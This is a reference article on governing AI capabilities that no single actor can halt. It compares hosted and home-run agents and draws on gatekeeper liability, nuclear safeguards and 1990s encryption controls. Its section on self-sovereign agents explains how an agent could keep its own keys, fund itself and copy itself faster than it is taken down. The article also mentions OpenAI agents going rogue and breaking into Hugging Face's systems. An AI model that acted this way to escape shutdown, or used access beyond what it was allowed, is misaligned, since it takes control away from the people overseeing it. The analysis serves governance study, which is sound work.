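# Oversight of AI capabilities that no single actor can halt

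## What it means to halt an AI system, and when nobody can

To *halt* an AI capability means to stop every running copy and keep anyone from restarting it, which is more than reducing its use. A company that runs a chatbot only on its own computers can halt it by switching it off. In a *diffuse deployment*, however, many independent parties run a capability on equipment that none of them controls as a whole, so no single developer, company or government can halt it. How to oversee such capabilities is a problem in AI governance, the field that studies the rules and institutions around artificial intelligence.

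### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using huge amounts of data, until the model's outputs improve. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A copy works exactly as well as the original.

The developer of a *closed* model, such as OpenAI with GPT-6, keeps the model's weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

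A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An *AI agent* is a model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides that software into a harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions, and a scaffold, which gives the model particular tools, memory and services. An *agent platform* is the software or service on which people build and run agents. Companies host some platforms as services, and users install others themselves. Users install the consumer agents OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with little supervision, and the paper gives them as examples of agents now used by people outside any organisation.

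### Four meanings of "stopping"

People who talk of stopping an AI may mean any of four acts, and the power to perform them lies with different parties.

Ending a process means stopping one running program on one machine. The machine's administrator can do this in seconds, and so can anyone able to cut its power. This does not affect other copies, and the file stays on the disk, so the owner can start the program again a minute later.

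Revoking access means refusing to serve a customer. The company that runs a model for others can close a customer's account or cancel the digital key that identifies the customer's software, and it can do so for one customer or for all of them. Either is enough to halt most present-day agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls termination "trivial" where a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money. But revocation works only if the customer has no copy of the model.

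Removing all copies of a model means deleting its weights wherever they are stored. The developer of a closed model can do this if nobody has stolen or leaked the weights. For an open-weight model, everyone who downloaded the weights or got them from someone else would have to delete them, and no one has a complete list of those people.

Preventing re-creation is the hardest of the four, because deleting a model achieves little if somebody can train an equivalent. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) collects estimates of how quickly the resources needed for training fall. One estimate is that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, that rate would cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about 140-fold, with a range of roughly 25-fold to 2,500-fold. The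 paper also cites a think-tank projection that the cost of training to a fixed level would fall a thousandfold in five years. These are extrapolations from 2024, and Kembery allowed that progress might hit a ceiling. They also concern abilities that some model already has, so they describe how quickly smaller groups can match earlier frontier models and are of little use for judging today's frontier. No single party can prevent re-creation, because a government can forbid training runs only on its own territory and a chip supplier can withhold hardware only from some buyers.

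Fully halting an AI system requires ending every running process, removing all copies or lastingly preventing anyone from running them, and ensuring that no other system replaces it. The developer of a closed model can do all but the last alone. Once the weights are released, the developer of an open-weight model can do these things only on its own machines.

### One agent in the cloud, another on a desk

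Two personal agents that do much the same work for their users show how far these powers can diverge.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had begun sending some tasks to cheaper models by the time it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, on 2 December. OpenAI could make that change centrally, and it could withdraw the service the same way.

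A user could instead download an open-weight model and run it in free agent software on a home computer. The agent can read the same inbox and visit the same shops. It needs the same kinds of things as a dot, but the parties who could take them away are mostly different.

| What the agent depends on | Who could withdraw it from a dot | Who could withdraw it from the agent at home |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI | Nobody but the user, who has a copy |
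| Hardware | OpenAI and the data centres it uses | The user, or the police if they find and seize the machine |
| Hosting | OpenAI, which supplies the cloud computer and the agent software | Nobody; the agent needs no host |
| Accounts | OpenAI, and each app or website the user connects | Each app or website the user connects |
| Money | The user, and the card issuer for purchases | The user, and the card issuer for purchases |
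| Network | OpenAI and the internet providers on the route | The user's internet provider, though the model still runs offline |

The company that trained the open-weight model is not in the right-hand column. OpenAI alone could end every dot. To end every agent run at home, every owner would have to cooperate, or every home would have to be searched.

Outside parties can still restrict an agent that someone runs at home. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked shopping attempts by Muse, Meta's rival agent, saying it failed to identify itself properly, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. A shop can also refuse an agent running on a home computer, if it recognises the agent. Purchases can be stopped at payment as well. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) describe a wallet that requires the user to authorise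 each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan and never shows the agent the real card number. The user at home may have no such safeguard, but a bank can still decline the card. And if the user connects the same free software to a closed model over the internet, that model's developer can again revoke access.

The model keeps running when an agent loses its accounts, money or network connection. Without a connection, the agent cannot book, buy or send anything, which is enough to prevent many harms, but it can still write malicious code for its owner to carry out of the house on a memory stick. By contrast, shutting down an agent's access to computing power "means ending that agent", according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). That holds for both agents here, which differ in who owns the computer they run on.

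### Concentrated in what sense?

People arguing over whether AI is "concentrated" often conflate three things that vary separately: who trains the models, who runs them for others, and who decides what they do. With Dots, one company trains and runs the models, so development and service are concentrated, but control, in the everyday sense of setting goals, is spread across a large number of users. With the open-weight model at home, development is still concentrated, because few organisations can afford to train a strong model, but users provide the service themselves. In one mixed case, someone downloads open weights and runs them on rented servers, so the service comes from a cloud company, not the developer.

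Whether an AI system can be halted depends on how few organizations run it for users. A handful of developers can decide which models to publish next year, but they can't control model files already on other people's computers.

The host of an AI agent can cut off its users whenever it likes, so in an open conflict the users have no real control. In ordinary times, however, the host depends on its customers' fees and has contracts with them. Cutting off everyone at once would be very expensive, and a company can have that power for years without using it. Any plan that relies on a host to halt an AI system therefore needs either a willing host or an authority able to compel it.

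### When agents meet other people's agents

Control also weakens when agents interact. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation owns and governs every agent, as when an insurer runs a claims-processing pipeline in-house. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. Each organisation governs its own agents and has to trust the framework to govern the others. In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparties on the public internet with no central authority, so it is sensible for them to distrust each other by default. The report's main finding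 is that the controls "move progressively beyond the deploying organisation's reach" with each tier, towards shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

An organisation in the singular tier can end every process in the system. A marketplace operator can expel a misbehaving agent, but the agent's owner may then run it somewhere else. In an open environment, an organisation can end only its own agents. The tiers therefore do not exactly match the distinction between hosted and home-run agents. For example, a dot that negotiates with a stranger's agent is in an open environment, but OpenAI can still switch the dot off.

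The finding comes from a literature analysis and industry interviews, not from measured failures, and most of the market has yet to reach the upper tiers. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found mainly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-service agents, and had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Consumers are moving faster, since a person at home can approve a risky agent without asking a compliance department. The report does not cover dealings between two consumers' agents, where organisations have the least control because none governs either side.

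### Agents without an operator

The discussion so far assumes that somebody runs the agent, but an agent may also have no operator. If the operator is known, a court or regulator can order them to stop it. If an operator exists but nobody can find them, that person could still stop the agent, but the authorities have to act through hosts, websites and payment companies instead.

An agent can enter that last condition without any change to its software. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents that outlive their owners, explains how. An agent can run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, and generate its own cryptographic keys there, so that nobody, including its deployer, can extract the keys or sign in its place. It earns money into its own wallet and spends it on computing, while the owner sets its objective and collects the surplus.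 If the owner dies, the agent can keep earning and spending. Early versions already exist on Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects are fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, brought the idea to a wider audience in an essay on Hyperdimensional. He drew on the work of the computer scientist Dawn Song, who co-wrote *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Ball lists four traits of a *self-sovereign agent*. Operational independence means it works without a human supervising in real time. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and pay for computing and whatever else it needs. Distributed presence, which Qu and colleagues call persistence, means it can move or copy itself between infrastructure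 providers, so that no one party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods and tools as circumstances change.

Being self-sovereign is different from being rogue. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they were rogue because no human had approved what they did. They were not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent might do honest paid work and break no law. Ball expects both kinds, and reports having met well-funded people who say they intend to release self-sovereign agents.

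Qu and colleagues arrange the traits in levels, each of which removes one way of stopping the agent. A Level 1 agent has a sponsor who can end it. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs, which requires its expected revenue over a period such as a week to at least equal the combined cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts (E[R] ≥ C). Cutting off its funding no longer stops it, but shutting down its one server does, no matter how much money it has. A Level 3 agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them, and it persists if the rate of new copies, s, exceeds the rate of takedowns, t. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own code and tactics when platforms act against it.

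The Level 3 condition concerns averages, but a small population can still die out by chance. If copies start and end independently at constant rates, the standard birth-death model gives n copies a (t/s)ⁿ chance of dying out, even when s is larger than t. When s is twice t, that chance is one in two for a single copy and about one in a thousand for ten. Early takedowns are therefore far more valuable than late ones. A cloud company that can remove a hundred copies at once also does better than the formula implies, because those copies don't end independently.

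Observers disagree about how close agents are to Level 2. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. A week at that price comes to about $168, which would leave about $32 for everything else. But the two figures belong to different systems, and the first comes from a LinkedIn post, so the comparison shows only that breaking even on narrow work is not absurd. As evidence that agents are further from Level 2, they cite a 2025 test in which the agent Manus succeeded on 2.5 percent of complete freelance projects. Agents have improved considerably since then, and Ball thinks the best current systems may already have all four traits.

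Money also matters because it can link an agent to its developer. Qu and colleagues expect early versions of these agents to share a wallet, or at least part of their profits, with the developer, because developers want the income. If an agent sends money to its developer, investigators have a person to look for, and if the wallet is fully shared, that person can leave the agent without funds by emptying it.

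Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments cannot keep self-sovereign agents out entirely. Central control "affects prevalence, not existence", they write, because an agent refused by one provider can go to another, or to another country. This argument depends on some provider always being willing to sell and on the agent being able to pay. Ball regards such agents as inevitable but sees the same dependence on suppliers as the main natural limit on their spread, since somebody has to supply the hardware and electricity for each additional copy of a large model.

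## What makes a control point work

An AI agent without an owner still has to buy computing from somebody, and the seller can refuse. The seller is therefore a *control point*, meaning a party or resource that a use must pass through and where it can be refused, monitored or made subject to conditions. Long before AI agents existed, legal scholars were asking when the state should require such parties to help enforce the law. They were thinking mostly of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

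### When to make a third party police others

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gave the standard account of gatekeeper liability, which penalises private parties who could have stopped misconduct by withholding their cooperation but did not. An auditor has no power to arrest anyone but can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts, and the threat of liability for signing them gives the auditor a reason to refuse. Kraakman proposed four conditions for using gatekeeper liability, and Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applied them to the internet.

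The first condition is serious misconduct that no practical penalty on the wrongdoers will deter. Libel on the online services of the early 1990s met this condition, because victims had trouble finding the people who posted it, and those people probably had too little money to be worth suing. Misconduct by a self-sovereign agent meets it more fully, since there is nobody to fine.

The second condition is that gatekeepers lack sufficient reason of their own to act. Insurers of nuclear plants already have a reason to inspect, because they pay after an accident, but the outside firms that companies hire to check their legal compliance often lack one. According to *Compliance Gatekeepers*, a legal study of such firms, they rarely face lawsuits even after colossal failures, and the company insiders who choose them do not necessarily want a strict checker.

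Third, the gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them. Spammers were vulnerable on this point because a handful of banks handled most payments for the goods they advertised. By contrast, when the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, Zittrain judged that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such programs. The newest ones no longer relied on a central website or service that a court could close. Zittrain expected regulators to next ask software developers to build in a way to recall or change a program after a user had obtained it. Developers of open-weight models have no such way to recall them.

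The fourth condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Two American libel cases show how a rule can discourage detection instead. In 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe, believing (wrongly, according to Zittrain) that it could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy did screen messages. The court accepted that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the decision in 1996, but rules for AI hosts could create the same problem, because a company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to look for misconduct.

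The cost of detection also depends on what the law asks a gatekeeper to do. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report what they notice; bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. A cloud company that checks new customers against a list of banned names is a bouncer. If it had to judge whether each customer's agent was pursuing a lawful goal, it would be a chaperone, which costs far more and intrudes on every honest customer, a burden Kraakman also took into account.

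Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls gatekeeper liability regimes "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers wary of new liability. Justifying one requires showing that adding the gatekeeper deters wrongdoing more cheaply than suing the people and firms responsible, which depends on many conditions at once. The argument concerns corporate wrongdoing, where there is a company to sue. It applies equally to most present-day AI agents, whose owners are known, but much less to an agent whose operator nobody can find.

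Timing also matters. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* notes that rules that act before a harm are more valuable when the harm is fast or irreversible, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Damages paid two years later do little for a hospital that lost power. But acting early requires someone to predict the harm, and a general-purpose technology has so many uses that rules written in advance tend to be too broad.

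### Putting numbers on a control

Kraakman's last two conditions lend themselves to rough measurement. *Coverage* is the share of a use that passes through parties who apply the control. *Detection* is the share of unwanted use that those parties recognise among what passes through. *Switching* is the share of blocked users who carry on by another route. Then:

reduction = coverage × detection × (1 − switching)

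The formula is this reference's own simplification, and the numbers that follow are invented to show how it behaves.

Suppose that companies carrying 90 percent of some unwanted use apply a check. They detect half of the unwanted use they carry, and four in five of the users they block switch to another company. The check then reduces unwanted use by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9 percent, even though it looks nearly universal. If coverage were 95 percent, detection were 90 percent and only one in five blocked users switched, the reduction would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684, or 68 percent.

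Most of that difference comes from switching. If the first control reached every company, its effect would rise only from 9 to 10 percent. Perfect detection would raise it to 18 percent, and halving the share who switch would raise it to 27 percent. Coverage is the least useful of the three to improve here, though policymakers often focus on it because they can count the companies that have signed up.

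The formula leaves out people whom the control deters from trying at all, so it may understate the control's effect. It assumes that a user who switches to another route loses nothing, although the new route may be slower or more expensive. It also leaves out honest users whom the control turns away by mistake. A company that refused everyone would have a perfect detection rate, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false refusals.

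Several weak controls can together remove much of the unwanted use. If three independent controls each remove 30 percent of it, about 34 percent remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). But real controls are seldom independent. A criminal with a convincing stolen identity may pass the cloud company's check, the bank's and the insurer's, and a country that declines to regulate one of those businesses often declines to regulate the others. In the worst case, all three controls catch the same careless 30 percent of users and miss the skilled ones, so the second and third add nothing and 70 percent remains. In the best case, each catches a different 30 percent and only 10 percent remains. Knowing how well each control works alone is therefore not enough to predict their combined effect. Somebody also has to study the users who got past the first control and see how many of them the second one stops.

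### Why the last host matters so much

Halting a capability requires full coverage, perfect detection and no switching. Suppose a government orders every company that hosts an AI agent to delete its copies, and each company complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, if there are 100 companies, and under 1 percent if there are 500.

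If the 500 hosts are of equal size, the same order still removes 99 percent of the use on average. But it is very unlikely to halt the use completely, because about five hosts will still have a copy and anyone they supply can start again. For a 90 percent chance that all 500 comply, each would need to comply with probability 0.9998. The government would do better if fewer separate parties had to comply. If three companies owned all 500 sites and each decided for all of its own, the chance of full compliance at the original 0.99 would be 97 percent.

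Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected. With most public goods, such as cleaner air, contributions add up, so one person who does nothing makes only a small difference. Efforts to reduce the use of an AI capability add up in the same way, but halting it requires every actor to stop.

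Another economist, Scott Barrett, has applied the idea to the eradication of smallpox. The disease could return from any country where it still circulated, so the campaign depended on the countries least able to carry it out. The last naturally caught case was in Somalia in 1977. It helped that rich countries had good reason to pay for work in poor ones, since every country could stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone everywhere.

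AI hosts have less incentive to comply than health ministries. As other hosts refuse an agent's business, the remaining ones can charge it more, so the last holdout profits most. Financial help and technical advice can bring in a host that is willing but unable to comply, as they did with smallpox. A host that profits from refusing has to be bought out or coerced. A government that wants to reduce a use should start with the biggest hosts, but one that wants to halt it has to worry most about the least cooperative hosts, however small.

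### Why some technologies are easier to govern

How many control points there are, and how good they are, depends heavily on the technology. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, tried to judge this systematically in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a book he edited in 2012. A *dual-use* technology is one that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the book by Michael Moodie, lists Tucker's five criteria for how governable such a technology is:

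- how mature it is
- how many scientific disciplines it combines
- whether it consists mainly of hardware or of intangible information
- how fast it is advancing
- how far it has spread internationally

Hardware is easier to govern than information because a seller can withhold it and an inspector can count it. Slow change helps because rules stay relevant, and a technology found in few countries needs fewer governments to agree. The effect of maturity is harder to judge. Moodie points out that uncertainty about a technology is greatest in its early years, which is also when rules could do most to steer it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe the same problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Regulators who act early may target the wrong risks, while those who wait may find the technology in the hands of people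 less willing to follow rules.

Tucker's contributors rated 14 current technologies as high, medium or low, both for governability and for the risk of misuse. Only one rated high on both: chemical microprocessing devices, which make chemicals in tiny, precisely controlled channels. But Sprinkle (2013), in a review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, noted that someone could make a useful quantity of a weapon chemical in a very small space, leaving nothing for a remote sensor to detect. Any control would therefore presumably have to apply to whoever makes or sells the devices. Moodie observed that the ratings were matters of judgment, and another group of experts might have set different priorities.

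The contributors had the most trouble with the criterion about hardware and information. One of them, Alexander Kelle, objected that DNA is a physical substance that also encodes information. AI weights are similarly hard to classify, because they are a file that does nothing without a computer. Sprinkle describes the book's distinction between explicit knowledge, which anyone can follow like a recipe, and tacit knowledge, the skill that laboratory workers gain through experience. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly, which may be one reason that published biology has not produced more weapons, though Tucker accepted that experts disagreed about its importance. AI weights differ from most information about weapons because the file contains the results of the training team's skill, so a person who downloads a model does not have to acquire that skill.

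Political scientists have studied the same problem in the context of treaties. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI a framework that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023, which is based on two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. If military and civilian uses look alike, a treaty needs inspectors with close access. If the technology is also widely used, those inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the treaty, and governments will refuse to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies used as weapons or to carry them, and the results fall into four groups.

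| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: treaties met few obstacles of this kind | Nuclear material: treaties were possible, with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties relied on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no treaties, and the ban on biological weapons has no standing inspectorate |

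Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The two sides could distinguish them from a distance, and the Americans dropped their demand for inspections.

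Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of the table and expect treaties to fail there. They suggest that states try to limit what others do with the technology, though they accept that states would then respond only after some damage. Daley is more hopeful about the training of the largest models. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve businesses, scientists and intelligence agencies, and an inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing. The two views are compatible because Vaynman and Volpe are mostly concerned with software and Daley with data centres. Both views also concern rival states. A government inspecting a company on its own territory can demand access by law and has less reason to fear espionage,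 so some controls that would fail in a treaty could still work at home.

### How well control of nuclear material has worked

Nuclear material is about the most favourable historical case for a control point. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapons generally use uranium enriched to around 90 percent, which takes a plant with large numbers of centrifuges. Plutonium requires a reactor to make it and another plant to separate it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses thresholds of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amounts at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

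Governments built two control points around this material, inspection and supply. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. Supply controls tightened after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will export only under certain conditions. These rules become legally binding in a member country only when it writes them into its own law.

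In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Five of them had tested weapons before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons anyway. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a weapon. The controls are only part of the reason so few states have the bomb, since many countries had allies to protect them or never wanted one, but they made trying to build one slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

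Each factor in the yardstick has failed at some point. Coverage failed because some countries stayed outside the treaty. Detection failed in Iraq, where the IAEA regularly inspected declared sites in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but countries may decline to sign it.

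Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, specialised in switching suppliers. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. When export rules blocked a purchase, the network bought elsewhere. It had centrifuge parts made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and shipped them through Dubai. Intelligence services, not IAEA inspectors, traced the shipments, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship stopped on its way to Libya with thousands of parts aboard. Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had bought a bomb design as well as parts, but had never got an enrichment plant working.

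Even in this favourable case, governments had to make a political decision about how much detection was enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two governments disagreed about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

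The IAEA has also mostly inspected countries without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it mainly monitors regional powers and that great powers have never accepted such invasive inspections themselves. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The nuclear record is therefore a precedent for slowing the spread of a capability to new countries, but it is much weaker evidence that the leading countries would stop developing one.

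### What AI shares with nuclear material

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs of AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal. Computing power is physical and comes through a supply chain with several chokepoints, and AI production may also tend to concentrate in a few companies. In those respects, training a leading model resembles enriching uranium, but running an already published model hardly does.

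| | Nuclear material | Training a leading AI model | Running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of advanced chips | One suitable computer, or several for the largest models |
| Visible site | Reactor, enrichment or reprocessing plant | Large data centre with a heavy power supply | Often none |
| Who handles it | Specialists | Specialists | Anyone |
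| Peaceful uses | Mainly energy and research | Nearly every industry | Nearly every industry |
| Can people copy it? | No | Yes, once the weights exist | Yes |

Misuse is harder to detect when a technology has many peaceful uses. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote in the foreword to Tucker's book that "the nuclear weapons genie stands alone", while biological and chemical weapons are like conjoined twins of useful science. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations* describes the non-military applications of nuclear technology as limited, those of biology as extensive and those of information technology as unlimited. Almost all the activity passing through a control point for AI will be legitimate, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than real cases.

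The thresholds also go out of date at different speeds. Sprinkle notes that uranium enrichment has changed little in concept for decades, and a bomb needs roughly as much material today as it did in 1970. By the estimates Kembery collected, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls so quickly that a threshold based on the size of a training run would have to be lowered constantly to cover the same abilities. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without another training run, by doing more computation while they work on an answer. Daley still defends monitoring large training runs for now, as a source of warning rather than a lasting measure of what a model can do.

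Nuclear and AI controls differ most in what happens after one fails. Nuclear controls have survived several serious failures in half a century, but a control on an AI model's weights may not survive one. A thief who takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has enough for perhaps one bomb, and the owner may notice that it is gone. The thief cannot make more uranium from it, and Pakistan's arsenal did not give everyone else access to a bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can give the copy to any number of others, none of whom has to repeat the training.

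Inspectors also have less time. A country that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, which gives other governments a chance to respond. A trained model is ready to use. Daley writes that a monitoring scheme that discovers a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the result "provides information, not a warning". Emery-Xu and colleagues see an argument for keeping advanced models closed, but add that this has to be done before the technology spreads.

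## Encryption: rules on the code and rules on the companies

Strong encryption had already spread beyond governments when the United States tried to contain it in the 1990s. The attempt failed, and people still cite it as proof that nobody can govern a technology made of information.

Encryption scrambles data so that anyone who intercepts it on its way to a bank or a shop sees only gibberish unless they have the right key, as the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*. A key is a long random number. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The scrambling method, or algorithm, can be public because the protection comes from keeping the key secret. Cryptographers prefer public algorithms, since more people will have tried to break them. But publication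 also gives every competent programmer what they need to write a working version. Some algorithms are so short that protesters in the 1990s wore T-shirts with a working program printed on them. A government can order one company to delete its copy, but it can't find every textbook and hard disk that contains the algorithm.

### The attempt to control the code

American law classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export products whose keys were no longer than 40 bits.

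In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread over the internet to users abroad. In 1993 the customs service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. Zimmermann had faced the risk of prison for three years, but people who already had PGP could keep using it.

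In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, offering the public strong encryption to which the government would hold a spare key. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, designed the Clipper chip for secure telephones. Each chip had its own key. Two federal agencies would each keep half of it, and the halves would be combined when police had legal authority for a wiretap. To let the police decrypt a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its identity number and the key for that call, in a form only the government could read. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct.

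Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that the Clipper chip's checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the hardware Blaze tested. The user could then encrypt at full strength, and the police could not use the block to decrypt the message. The trick was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone when the US government held the key. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

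Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Three appeal judges ruled 2–1 in Bernstein's favour in 1999, but their court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before any rehearing. The case therefore left no binding appellate ruling, though another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech in 2000. Programmers have used the argument since, including against US sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments.

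Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. The government relaxed the rules partly because of the courts. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors whose governments did not restrict them.

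### What the export rules achieved

For several years, the controls weakened the encryption that most people outside North America used. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. An intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster.

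The rules worked on companies because companies had products to ship and revenue to lose. They had little effect on people who cared enough about secrecy to install PGP. The rules were therefore a poor way to read the messages of careful spies and criminals, but they did much to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable.

Some of the harm from weakening encryption in products meant for foreigners came fifteen years after the export rules ended, and it affected Americans too. Many websites had kept the old export-grade modes so that they could still communicate with old browsers. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone positioned between a browser and a website could trick both into using a weak export-grade key. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the encrypted sites with certificates that browsers trusted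 were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's public website. Two months later, a second attack, Logjam, exploited another remnant of the same rules.

### Police take over the phone networks

Governments had more success with companies that sold encrypted phones to criminals. EncroChat, the best known, sold modified Android handsets with a subscription of about €1,500 for six months. French and Dutch police found its servers in France and used them to install malware on the handsets, which let them read messages on the phones without breaking the encryption. Investigators followed conversations for more than two months in 2020, until EncroChat noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

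| Network | How police gained access | Size | Reported results |
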